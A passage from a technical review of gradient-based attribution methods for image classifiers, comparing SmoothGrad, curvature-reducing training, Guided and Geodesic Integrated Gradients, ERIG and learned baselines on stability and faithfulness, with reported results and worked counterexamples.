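This bound applies to probabilities, for which F is 1, but usually not to a ReLU network's logits, which can grow without limit. It is also very loose for images. With σ = 0.2 and pixel values from 0 to 1, it allows the gradient to change by up to 50 per unit of distance. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of 12, so the bound allows the gradient to change by about 600. But at this noise level, the gradient of a blurred probability is never longer than 2.

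Wang and colleagues compare the bound with one for the plain gradient, which they say is proportional to the model's largest slope. ReLU is a counterexample because its slope never exceeds 1 but jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the change in slope per unit of distance can be arbitrarily large for inputs close to zero.

They also propose Uniform Gradient, which replaces the Gaussian noise with noise spread evenly over a range r on either side of each value. The average slope over an interval is the total change divided by the interval's width. If the noise is independent across pixels, the score for pixel i is therefore the average of

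[f(xᵢ + r) − f(xᵢ − r)] / (2r)

over random values of the other pixels. It measures the effect of a finite change in one pixel while its surroundings vary.

Wang and colleagues attacked each method directly, using a version of Dombrowski and colleagues' attack that could change each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels out of 255. They multiplied the gradient, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient maps by the input. The table summarizes the cosine distance between the maps before and after the attack as the area under the curve across the four attack sizes. Lower values mean more stable maps.

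| Images | Gradient | IG | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Flower photographs | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Smoothing roughly halved the change on ImageNet but helped less on the smaller images. The result also depends on how the change is measured. On CIFAR-10, the highest-ranked pixels of Uniform Gradient overlapped almost perfectly before and after the attack, but the map's centre of mass moved slightly more than the plain gradient's.

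These attacks may have been far from the worst case. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet images to attack only the plain gradient, then ran the other methods on the altered images. The distances were again 0.47 for SmoothGrad and 0.41 for Uniform Gradient. Attacks designed for the smoothed maps should have done better than one designed for the plain gradient, so the equal distances suggest that the 50 steps the researchers used weren't enough to find the most damaging changes.

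### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

Neither paper's attacks show that a smoothed map describes the original model. In their 2025 paper on complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues object that smoothing simplifies a map by explaining a surrogate instead of the original model. They try to measure both the gain in simplicity and the departure from the original.

Their measure of complexity is the expected frequency of the map,

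EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω. If the scores alternate between high and low from one pixel to the next, the pattern repeats every two pixels and its frequency is 0.5. If it repeats every 20 pixels, the frequency is 0.05. A grainy map therefore has a higher expected frequency than one made of smooth patches. They convert the scores to ranks first, so the size of the scores has no effect.

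Their measure of departure is the explanation gap, the squared difference between the gradients of the original model f and the surrogate f̃, added up over the data:

∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

The plain gradient has no surrogate, so its gap is zero by definition. For many other methods, the surrogate has no known explicit formula, so Mehrpanah and colleagues instead use the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the plain gradient map and the method's map.

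The table gives averages over 1,000 images, in the paper's units. The first model is a small convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The other two are pretrained ImageNet models.

| Method | EF, small ReLU network | Gap, small ReLU network | Gap, ResNet-50 | Gap, ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
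| IG | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

On the small network, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM all made the maps simpler and had large gaps. SmoothGrad's gap was much smaller on ResNet-50 and almost vanished on the vision transformer. Guided backpropagation made ResNet-50's maps more complex (0.294, compared with 0.263 for the gradient), so it doesn't always smooth them.

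The substitute measure can miss large differences between maps because sliding a map sideways, with wrap-around at the edges, doesn't change its power spectrum. A map that highlighted the wrong side of the picture could therefore have a measured gap of zero. This invariance, which Mehrpanah and colleagues list as an advantage, makes a low value weak evidence of faithfulness. IG's value of 0.007 means only that its maps are about as grainy as the gradient's.

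SmoothGrad doesn't need the substitute. Its map is the surrogate's gradient, so anyone with both maps can compute the gap directly by subtracting one from the other. The same is true of beta-smoothing when applied to the gradient.

### The slope at a point and behaviour nearby

The definition of the explanation gap treats the slope at x as the correct explanation. Some researchers instead evaluate explanations by how well they predict finite changes, and by that standard an average over the neighbourhood can be more accurate than the exact slope.

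For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a straight line with tiny ripples. At x = 0 its slope is 11. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 averages out the ripples and gives a slope of 1.

| Change in x | True change in f | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change in the input, and SmoothGrad approximates the response to a larger change. A ripple sin(ωx) in the output contributes to the gradient in proportion to ω, so fast ripples dominate the gradient even if they hardly affect the output. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies that contribution by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is close to zero for any ripple with a wavelength much shorter than σ.

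Yeh and colleagues' result on infidelity makes the argument general. If the perturbations are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, SmoothGrad with the same noise has the lowest possible infidelity, meaning the lowest mean squared error in predicting the change in output. Infidelity is quadratic in the slopes, so we can also calculate how much worse the plain gradient does:

infidelity of ∇f − infidelity of SmoothGrad = σ² ‖∇f(x) − SmoothGrad(x)‖².

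The explanation gap sums the squared distance on the right over the data. A larger distance means that SmoothGrad is less accurate as a report of the slope at x, but has a greater advantage over the gradient in predicting the effect of noise of that size. In the example, the squared distance is 100 and σ² is 0.01, so the gradient's mean squared error is higher than SmoothGrad's by 1.

Both sides can be right about the model, because they want to know different things about it. Someone checking how a classifier responds to the smallest possible change needs the plain gradient. An engineer who wants to know what happens if every sensor reading is off by about 5% should average the gradient over errors of about that size. A SmoothGrad map is hard to interpret without its noise level, σ, which determines the size of the input changes it averages over.

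The argument for averaging justifies SmoothGrad only for Gaussian perturbations with the same σ, and strong noise creates grainy pictures unlike the training data. Beta-smoothing has even less support. In a deep network, it doesn't correspond to an average over any known set of inputs, so no similar theorem shows which changes it predicts well. Dombrowski and colleagues show that it improves stability, but they don't compare it with the original network on a faithfulness test.

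The choice between the gradient and SmoothGrad matters much less if the model is nearly linear around x. For an input with n features, the two can differ by at most σ√n times the largest ‖H‖ in the surrounding space, where σ is the standard deviation of SmoothGrad's noise and H is the Hessian. Training a less curved model can therefore make the two explanations more similar.

### Penalizing curvature in training

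An explanation of a retrained model describes the model that people will use, so the objection to surrogates doesn't apply. But retraining produces a different model, so it can't help an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

The most direct approach is to penalize the Hessian during training. In a ReLU network, this seems impossible because the logits have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues penalize the Hessian of the training loss instead, which also contains the curvature of the softmax. Within one linear region of the network, the cross-entropy loss has the Hessian

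W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ,

where the columns of W are the gradients of the logits and p is the list of class probabilities. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), adds a multiple of this matrix's largest eigenvalue to the loss. They can find the eigenvalue from a matrix with one row and column per class, so for CIFAR-10 they need only a 10-by-10 matrix.

With two classes, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the difference between the two logit gradients. Training can lower it by shrinking those gradients or by making the network more confident, and neither requires the logits to be less curved. The formula also leaves out the kinks between linear regions, where all of the logits' own curvature lies. Any improvement in stability might therefore come largely from smaller gradients.

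Wang and colleagues tested SSR on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using the same attack and cosine measure as above. They compared it with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to raise its loss, and with IG-NORM, which penalizes changes in IG around each training image.

| Training | Gradient | IG | SmoothGrad | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
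| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | not given | not given |
| SSR | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

These experiments tested the explanations only for stability. SSR made all three more stable and took less time than adversarial training. IG-NORM's maps hardly changed, but its network classified only half of the training images correctly. The accuracies in the table are for training images, and the paper gives no comparable figure for ordinary training, so SSR's effect on accuracy is unclear. However, tripling the penalty lowered training accuracy from 81% to 62% without consistently improving stability.

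### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues avoid calculating Hessians during training by limiting each layer separately. For two one-variable layers, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′) × f₁′.

The second layer's curvature contributes more if the first layer stretches its input. For a full network, a similar sum bounds the normalized curvature (the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient). Each layer contributes its own curvature, multiplied by its width and by the largest slopes of the layers before it. The paper's printed formula also multiplies each term by the layer's own slope, which makes the bound too low if that slope is less than 1.

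To keep this sum small, they change three parts of the network:

- Each activation becomes a centred softplus, (1/β) log((1 + exp(βz))/2). Training adjusts β, and a penalty keeps it low.
- Each fully connected or convolutional layer is divided by its largest stretching factor, so its slope is at most 1.
- Each batch normalization layer, which rescales the values passing through it, has a limit on its scaling. Training adjusts this limit too, again with a penalty.

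Ordinary softplus would cause problems at low β, because applying it n times to zero gives log(n + 1)/β, which grows with the network's depth and goes to infinity as β approaches zero. The centred version maps zero to zero for any β, and it approaches the line z/2 as β falls. Batch normalization needed a looser limit on its slope than the other layers, because the network often failed to train with that slope restricted to 1.

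The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The curvature values are for the loss, averaged over test images. The gradient penalty directly discourages large input gradients.

| Training | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Test accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6,062 | 270.9 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 1,053 | 70.4 | 77.4% | 100 |
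| Low-curvature network | 1,144 | 69.5 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 777 | 89.5 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 154 | 25.3 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 501 | 63.8 | 77.0% | 500 |

The full combination reduced normalized curvature by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy. The new layers alone did no better than softplus with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), an existing, simpler method that took no longer than ordinary training. The gradient penalty also lowered normalized curvature, although this measure is meant to be independent of the gradient's size. Srinivas and colleagues suggest this happens because part of the loss's Hessian depends on the logits' gradients, as in the formula for SSR.

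They also prove that if the normalized curvature never exceeds C, moving the input a distance r changes the gradient, relative to its original length, by at most rC exp(rC), which is about rC for small r. When they added random noise to test images, the gradients of the least curved networks changed about a tenth as much as those of ordinary networks, close to what the formula predicts.

This is good evidence of stability under very small random changes. The longest noise vectors had length 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that changes each of an image's 3,072 values by about 0.002 on average, less than half a grey level. The experiments didn't include the attacks that researchers use against explanations, which can change each pixel by several grey levels in a carefully chosen direction.

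Srinivas and colleagues didn't test faithfulness, but their results imply that the new networks' gradients should predict the effects of small finite input changes more accurately. The size of the Hessian limits the gradient's error over a small step, and the average Hessian norm fell by a factor of 39. The researchers don't say whether this gain extends to removing whole features, which changes the input much more. Their method doesn't cover self-attention layers, so it can't yet be applied to transformers.

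### Smooth activations and simpler maps

Mehrpanah and colleagues also used softplus during training, but they measured the complexity of the maps instead of the curvature. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at two resolutions, with ten random starts for each. In every case, the expected frequency of the gradient map was lower on average when β was smaller.

On Imagenette, training a softplus network with β = 0.9 reduced the gradient's expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.202. This is lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network, and there is no explanation gap because the map is the model's own gradient. Applying SmoothGrad to the softplus network changed little, producing a gap of 0.005 compared with 0.104 on the ReLU network.

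Smoothing a network can reduce its accuracy, which is easy to overlook. To make the comparison fair, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once a network reached a fixed validation accuracy, which was only 60% for Imagenette. When they removed this cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks were less accurate than the ReLU network, and the link between β and the spectrum of the maps became less clear.

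Smooth activations didn't have the same effect in a vision transformer. When trained from scratch on Imagenette, the transformer had an expected frequency of 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with the smooth function GELU. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that this is the opposite of what they predicted and conclude that the transformer's architecture matters more than its activation function. Architecture also mattered in the convolutional networks, where batch normalization made the maps much more complex but depth made little difference.

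A lower expected frequency isn't evidence of lower curvature, better stability or better faithfulness. A linear model whose weights vary randomly from pixel to pixel has a gradient map that looks like noise and has a high expected frequency, but the model has no curvature and the map is stable and exactly correct. Smoothing that map would make it easier to look at but less accurate. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that sharp transitions in a model show up as grainy maps when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but the linear model shows that graininess can have other causes.

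### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues tested both stability and faithfulness. They start with bounds for a single-layer model, f(x) = h(w·x). Let K₁ be the largest absolute slope of h and K₂ its largest absolute second derivative. If the input moves a distance r and the baseline stays fixed,

change in gradient ≤ K₂‖w‖² r,

change in IG ≤ (K₁‖w‖ + ½K₂‖w‖²‖d‖) r,

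where d is the input minus the baseline. For the gradient, w·x changes by at most ‖w‖r, so the slope of h changes by at most K₂‖w‖r, and the gradient is that slope times w. The two terms for IG come from the average slope and the curvature along the path, as in the earlier formula for IG's sensitivity.

Bhusal and colleagues use these bounds to argue for training less curved models. But only the length of the gradient can change in such a model, so the bounds can't explain why a deep network's map would shift from one part of an image to another.

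Their method combines adversarial training with a small smoothing block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. At this point, the network represents the image as a stack of feature maps. The smoothing block blurs each map with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the original maps, so the network doesn't have to discard fine detail.

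They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with smoothing. They measured stability with relative output stability (ROS; lower is better), which divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the logits and takes the largest result among nearby inputs. They measured faithfulness with ROAD (higher is better), a removal test that replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours.

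| Dataset and training | Accuracy | ROS, gradient | ROS, IG | ROAD, gradient | ROAD, IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 | 7.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 9.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3% | 11.77 | 8.56 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33 | 4.25 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 | 4.48 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
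| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8% | 2.54 | 4.36 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 | 5.56 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 5.60 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Imagenette, with smoothing | 66.6% | 2.77 | 5.57 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and by 26 on Imagenette, where smoothing lowered it by another 4. These losses are far larger than those Srinivas and colleagues found, though the two studies used different attack strengths in training.

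The smoothing block improved ROS in all six comparisons with adversarial training alone. Ordinary training still has the best ROS in every case in this table, although Bhusal and colleagues say that the block restores stability. (Another table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for IG on CIFAR-10, which would be better than ordinary training.) Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, the median filter had the best ROS for the gradient and the worst for IG.

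ROS may also be unfair to adversarial training. If the maps of two models change by the same amount but one model's logits change half as much, that model's ROS is twice as high. Adversarial training aims to keep the output steady, so it can raise ROS without making the maps less stable. This is supported by a second test, which compared maps before and after adding Gaussian noise to the image. Adversarial training made the maps more similar than ordinary training did, and smoothing made them even more similar.

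The faithfulness results are mixed. Adding smoothing to adversarial training raised the gradient's ROAD score on all three datasets, but lowered IG's score on two and left it unchanged on the third. Comparisons with ordinary training are harder to interpret because the scores come from removing pixels from the inputs of different models. A model that is more easily disrupted by missing pixels can get a higher score even if its explanation is no better.

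Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from the three kinds of model. On a five-point scale, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The ratings for trust in the model's classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. The participants weren't asked to predict anything about the models, so the ratings measure how convincing the maps looked. They trusted the ordinary models least, although those models were about 10 percentage points more accurate on both datasets in the study.

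## Choosing baselines and paths that avoid curved regions

Instead of smoothing or retraining, path methods keep the model and its exact gradients but evaluate the gradients at different points. Researchers have changed the path to the input, the way each step's effect is divided among features, and the baseline. As shown earlier, if every feature moves only towards its final value, changing the path affects the scores only when features interact. Features nearly always interact in image classifiers, so the choice of path matters.

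### Moving low-gradient features first

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues) traces much of the noise in IG maps to large gradients that point away from the path. In one example, the classifier's output hardly changes beyond α = 0.3, but its gradients stay large. Their directions are also similar along the path, so their contributions to the scores of irrelevant pixels add up instead of cancelling.

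Ideally, Kapishnikov and colleagues would choose the path γ that minimizes the total size of all the contributions,

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α)| dα.

Finding that path would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so their method, Guided IG, uses a greedy rule instead:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting at the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
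3. Move these pixels towards their final values, and add each one's slope times its movement to its score.
4. Repeat until the image matches the input.

The attributions still add up to the change in output. But each step depends on the one before, so software can't compute the gradients for one image in parallel, as it can for IG.

The rule works well when some features matter only at unnatural points along the straight path. Take

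f = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₁)(x₂ − x₃),

with every feature going from 0 to 1. Here x₂ and x₃ affect the output only while x₁ is between 0 and 1, much as a background pixel might affect a classifier only in unnaturally dim pictures. IG gives scores of 1, 1.67 and −1.67. Guided IG moves x₂ and x₃ first, because their slopes are zero at the baseline, and gives 1, 0 and 0. These scores match what happens at the input, where changing x₂ or x₃ has no effect.

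Guided IG moves features with small slopes early, on the assumption that they are unimportant. This can give misleading scores if the output saturates. In the earlier logistic model of 3x₁ + x₂, x₂ always has the smaller slope, so it moves first and gets its credit before the output levels off. If Guided IG moves one feature at a time, x₁ and x₂ get scores of 0.25 and 0.23, compared with 0.36 and 0.12 for IG. Guided IG's scores are nearly equal even though x₁ has three times the weight. For min(3x₁ + x₂, 1), which saturates completely, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.

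Guided IG's path also depends on the model, so the method loses another of IG's properties. With IG, the scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of their separate scores, because IG uses the same path for both models and for their sum. Guided IG may use a different path for each of the three, so its scores may not add up this way.

### How well Guided IG works

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided IG on closed paths that run from an image through two random points and back. They define the correct score for every pixel as zero, because each closed path has a reverse that cancels it. Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than IG's in three ImageNet classifiers.

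This test favours methods with small scores, which Guided IG tries to produce. It also counts real interactions between inputs as errors. For the function x₁x₂, running IG from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and back to (0, 0) gives total scores of −½ for x₁ and ½ for x₂, even though the scores for each step are exact.

Two other tests used images, and higher scores are better in both. One measured how well the attributions predicted which pixels human annotators had marked, where chance gives 0.5. The other revealed the regions with the highest attributions and tracked the model's confidence.

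| Method | Annotations, ImageNet | Annotations, retinal photographs | Confidence, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 | 0.371 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.619 | 0.516 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 | 0.546 |

The path must pass through anchors, which are points on the straight line. With 20 anchors, the method divides the line into 21 segments and applies the greedy rule within each. Without anchors, Guided IG did worse on the retinal photographs than an edge detector, which ignores the model. There were only 165 photographs, but the drop from IG's 0.833 is large. For a smooth model, Guided IG approaches IG as anchors are added, so the best results came from a compromise between IG and Guided IG without anchors.

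The confidence test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, since a model may rely on pixels that annotators ignore. On that test, Guided IG without anchors improved on IG by only 0.017. On Open Images, another photograph collection, it did worse than IG (0.634 against 0.694), but using 40 anchors raised its score to 0.734.

### Shortest paths through the model's output

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* selects the whole route at once. Its method, Geodesic IG, defines the squared length of a small step δ as (∇f·δ)², so the length of a path is

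∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(t))·γ′(t)| dt.

The length of a path is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it. If the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.5, the path has length 1.5. Geodesic IG integrates the gradients along the shortest path, called a geodesic.

For models with few features, the method samples a few thousand points, connects each to its nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route through the resulting graph. An image has too many dimensions for this, so the method instead adjusts an entire curve to keep it away from steep regions.

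The paper's main example is the network described earlier that separates two crescents of points. The paper explains the network's output at 10,000 points, using a baseline of (−0.5, −0.5). The output is nearly constant within each crescent, so the paper argues that the score for each feature, horizontal or vertical, should be about the same for all points in the same crescent. IG violates this for some points, whereas Geodesic IG gives nearly uniform scores.

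Equal outputs don't always imply equal explanations. For example, the function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) equals 1 at both (3, 0) and (0, 3), which lie in the same flat region. But (3, 0) differs from the baseline (0, 0) only in x₁, and (0, 3) differs only in x₂, so their explanations should differ.

### The no-cancellation axiom

The paper turns its objection to IG into an axiom, no-cancellation completeness. The absolute scores must add up to the absolute change in output:

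Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |f(x) − f(b)|.

This rules out explanations in which a large positive score offsets a large negative one. The paper claims that a path method satisfies the axiom if and only if its path is a geodesic.

A linear model is a counterexample to this claim. For f = 2x₁ − x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, every path gives scores of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add to 3, but the output changes by only 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. The negative score is correct because x₂ lowers the output. The claim would need a further condition that excludes features with opposing effects.

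The length formula also allows cancellation because it adds up the features' contributions before taking the absolute value. For example, the output of x₁² − x₂² rises steadily along the straight line from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so that line is a shortest path, or geodesic. Its scores are 3 and −1, which partly cancel. Guided IG's ideal path minimizes a more suitable quantity, the sum of the contributions' absolute values. This sum is never smaller than Σ|Aᵢ|, so the axiom holds if the sum equals the change in output.

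For the same reason, a geodesic needn't avoid steep regions, although the paper says it avoids them as far as possible. Moving through a steep region at right angles to the gradient leaves the output unchanged and adds nothing to the length. Large gradients at right angles to the path caused the noisy scores on the flat stretches that Miglani and colleagues studied. The image version may still reduce this noise, since it searches for curves that avoid steep regions.

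Geodesic IG can also highlight black objects when the baseline is black. In one example, it marks black jets that IG misses. A pixel that is black at both ends of the path can get a nonzero score only if it brightens and then darkens along the way. Such detours can create scores for features whose values are the same at both ends, as in the earlier example where x₂ rose and fell again and received a score of −1. It is hard to tell from the map whether the jets' scores reflect the model's use of black pixels or just the shape of the detour.

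The paper reports that Geodesic IG clearly beat the other methods tested on two masking measures, using photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. Both measures mask the pixels with the largest absolute scores and record how far the model's prediction falls, so they do not use the signs of the scores, where the no-cancellation axiom is most doubtful.

### Reweighting the steps

Some methods keep the straight path but change how each part of it contributes to the scores. Integrated Decision Gradients gives more weight to points where the output changes quickly. Other methods divide the change in output at each small step among the features.

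Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe several methods in this form. IDGI divides each change in proportion to the squared slopes. Their own method, ERIG, gives feature i the share

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and τ is a constant called the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the features with the steepest slopes. A high one divides the change almost equally. Among all ways of dividing the change that put a given average weight on the squared slopes, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most even.

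The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the scores satisfy the no-cancellation axiom if the output rises all along the path. The table shows the result for two linear functions, with both features going from 0 to 1.

| Function | IG | IDGI | ERIG, τ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 2, −1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| x₁, ignoring x₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.42 |

In the first row, IDGI and ERIG both give a positive score to a feature that lowers the output. In the second row, ERIG assigns 42% of the change to a feature the model doesn't use, because exp(0) is 1. ERIG's shares also depend on the output's units. If we multiply 2x₁ − x₂ by ten, ERIG gives nearly all of the change to x₁.

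Myana and colleagues prove a bound on how much ERIG scores change when the input moves a small distance r. Let L be the largest slope of the model, K the largest rate at which its gradient changes, and D the length of the path. The bound has two parts:

(L + ½KD) r, from changes in how the output rises along the path,

L²KDr / (2τ), from changes in the shares.

Raising the temperature shrinks only the second part. The first part still contains the curvature K, so the method doesn't entirely remove the effect of curvature. The theorem also requires K to be finite, which excludes unmodified ReLU networks.

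In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, ERIG was only 0.44% better on average than the best competing method on measures of faithfulness. These measures depend only on how a method ranks the features, and within a single step ERIG ranks them in the same order as IDGI, so similar results are unsurprising.

The gains in stability were much larger. On average over three measures, ERIG's maps changed about 55 times less than those of the next-best method. But two of the measures use the raw size of the change, which favours methods with small scores. For example, a map that spreads an output change of 1 evenly over an ImageNet picture's 150,528 values has a length of 0.003, so it can't change by much. On the third measure, which divides the change by the map's length, ERIG was 1.4 to 13 times better than the next-best method.

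Even relative stability can come from uninformative scores. At a very high temperature, every pixel gets the same score, so the map's pattern can't change. Myana and colleagues found that stability improved sharply up to about τ = 3, where faithfulness and agreement with object outlines were near their best. At higher temperatures, the maps became less informative. They caution that low noise and high stability don't guarantee faithfulness.

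### Keeping the path near the data

None of these methods ensures that the images along the path look real. Manifold IG tries to do this by measuring distance with a geometry learned from data, as *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* explains. This geometry can come from a generative model, which produces images from a small set of numbers. The path then passes through images the model can produce instead of faded copies of the input. MA-GIG, a 2026 successor, also uses a generative model to keep the path near the data.

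This approach assumes that the generator represents the data well, and it still needs a realistic baseline. It also doesn't prevent the manipulation in the loan example, where the whole path already lay within the data.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses a generative model to choose both the baseline and the path. The method trains a network, called a rectified flow, that turns random noise into images by specifying how each pixel's value should change at each moment. To explain an image, the method runs this process backwards to a noise image, which becomes the baseline. It then runs the process forwards again and adds up the classifier's gradients along the way.

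The ideal flow would use the least total movement, measured by average squared speed, to turn the noise distribution into the image distribution. The paper uses this principle because it doesn't depend on the classifier's gradients. The generator determines the path, and the classifier only determines how the scores are divided along it.

However, the explanation then also depends on the generator. The paper warns that biases in the generator can affect the scores. The explanations also varied between training runs. When the flow was trained with three different random seeds, the average rank correlation between the resulting maps was only 0.66. A second round of training, which straightens the paths, raised it to 0.88.

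### Separating the baseline from the route

In the ideal flow, each noise image moves to its picture in a straight line, so the method reduces to integrated gradients (IG) with a specially chosen baseline. A trained flow only approximates this, so its paths bend slightly, and experiments can test whether the bend helps.

The paper's test used a subset of CIFAR-10. It compared the learned path with a straight line between the same endpoints and with IG from its usual baseline. A lower score is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion.

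| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion, blur | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG, usual baseline | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Straight line, learned baseline | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |
| Learned path, learned baseline | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |

Changing the baseline improved all three results. Replacing the straight line with the learned path made both deletion scores slightly worse and the insertion score slightly better. The paper concludes that the bend in the learned path gave no consistent advantage and that the choice of baseline contributed to the improvement.

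The result suggests that the baseline mattered more than the path, but only for nearly straight paths. In the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment, the learned paths were on average 2.3% longer than a straight line. The paper also doesn't report the spread of the results for this comparison, and on black deletion the difference between paths (0.007) was not much smaller than the difference between baselines (0.010).

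A strongly bent path can raise or lower agreement with the annotations more than a change of baseline does. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared IG with Guided IG between fixed endpoints. On ImageNet with a black baseline, switching from IG to Guided IG raised agreement from 0.655 to 0.712, while keeping the straight path and averaging over two random baselines raised it only to 0.689. On retinal photographs, the same change of baseline lowered agreement by 0.04, while unanchored Guided IG lowered it by 0.21.

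### Unlearning an image to find a baseline

UNI, the method in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, keeps the straight path and uses the model to choose a baseline for each image. The paper argues that fixed baselines introduce assumptions that aren't in the model. A black baseline treats dark pixels as unimportant, a blurred baseline does the same to smooth areas, and a noisy baseline to fine grain. In the paper's examples, IG misses a boat's dark hull with a black baseline and meaningful features of blurred pictures with a blurred baseline.

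UNI has three stages. It first makes a copy of the model that is worse at classifying the image x. Let θ be the model's weights and ℓ its loss on x with the correct label. One step of gradient ascent gives new weights

θ̂ = θ + η ∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ‖,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights and η, the length of the step, is 1. Training normally lowers the loss, so this step partly reverses what the model learned about the image.

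The second stage searches for an altered image x + δ to which the original model responds as the worsened copy responds to x. It minimizes

KL( F(x; θ̂) ‖ F(x + δ; θ) ),

where F is the list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. The search takes ten steps and rescales δ to a length of 0.25 after each. Matching all the classes, not just the predicted one, is meant to exclude images that lower the right probability for the wrong reason.

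The last stage runs ordinary IG from x + δ to x in 15 steps, using the gradients of the original model, not the worsened copy. The paper also argues that unlearning smooths the model's decision boundaries around the image, but any smoothing occurs in the copy, so it can affect the explanation only through the choice of baseline.

The baseline differs very little from the original image. If an ImageNet picture's pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.25 changes a typical value by about 0.0006, a sixth of one grey level. On a measure of perceptual difference, the baselines scored 0.014 to 0.025 on average. Yet the models' confidence fell by 70% to 95%. The baseline is therefore what researchers usually call an adversarial image. It still shows the object to a viewer, although the paper describes it as featureless.

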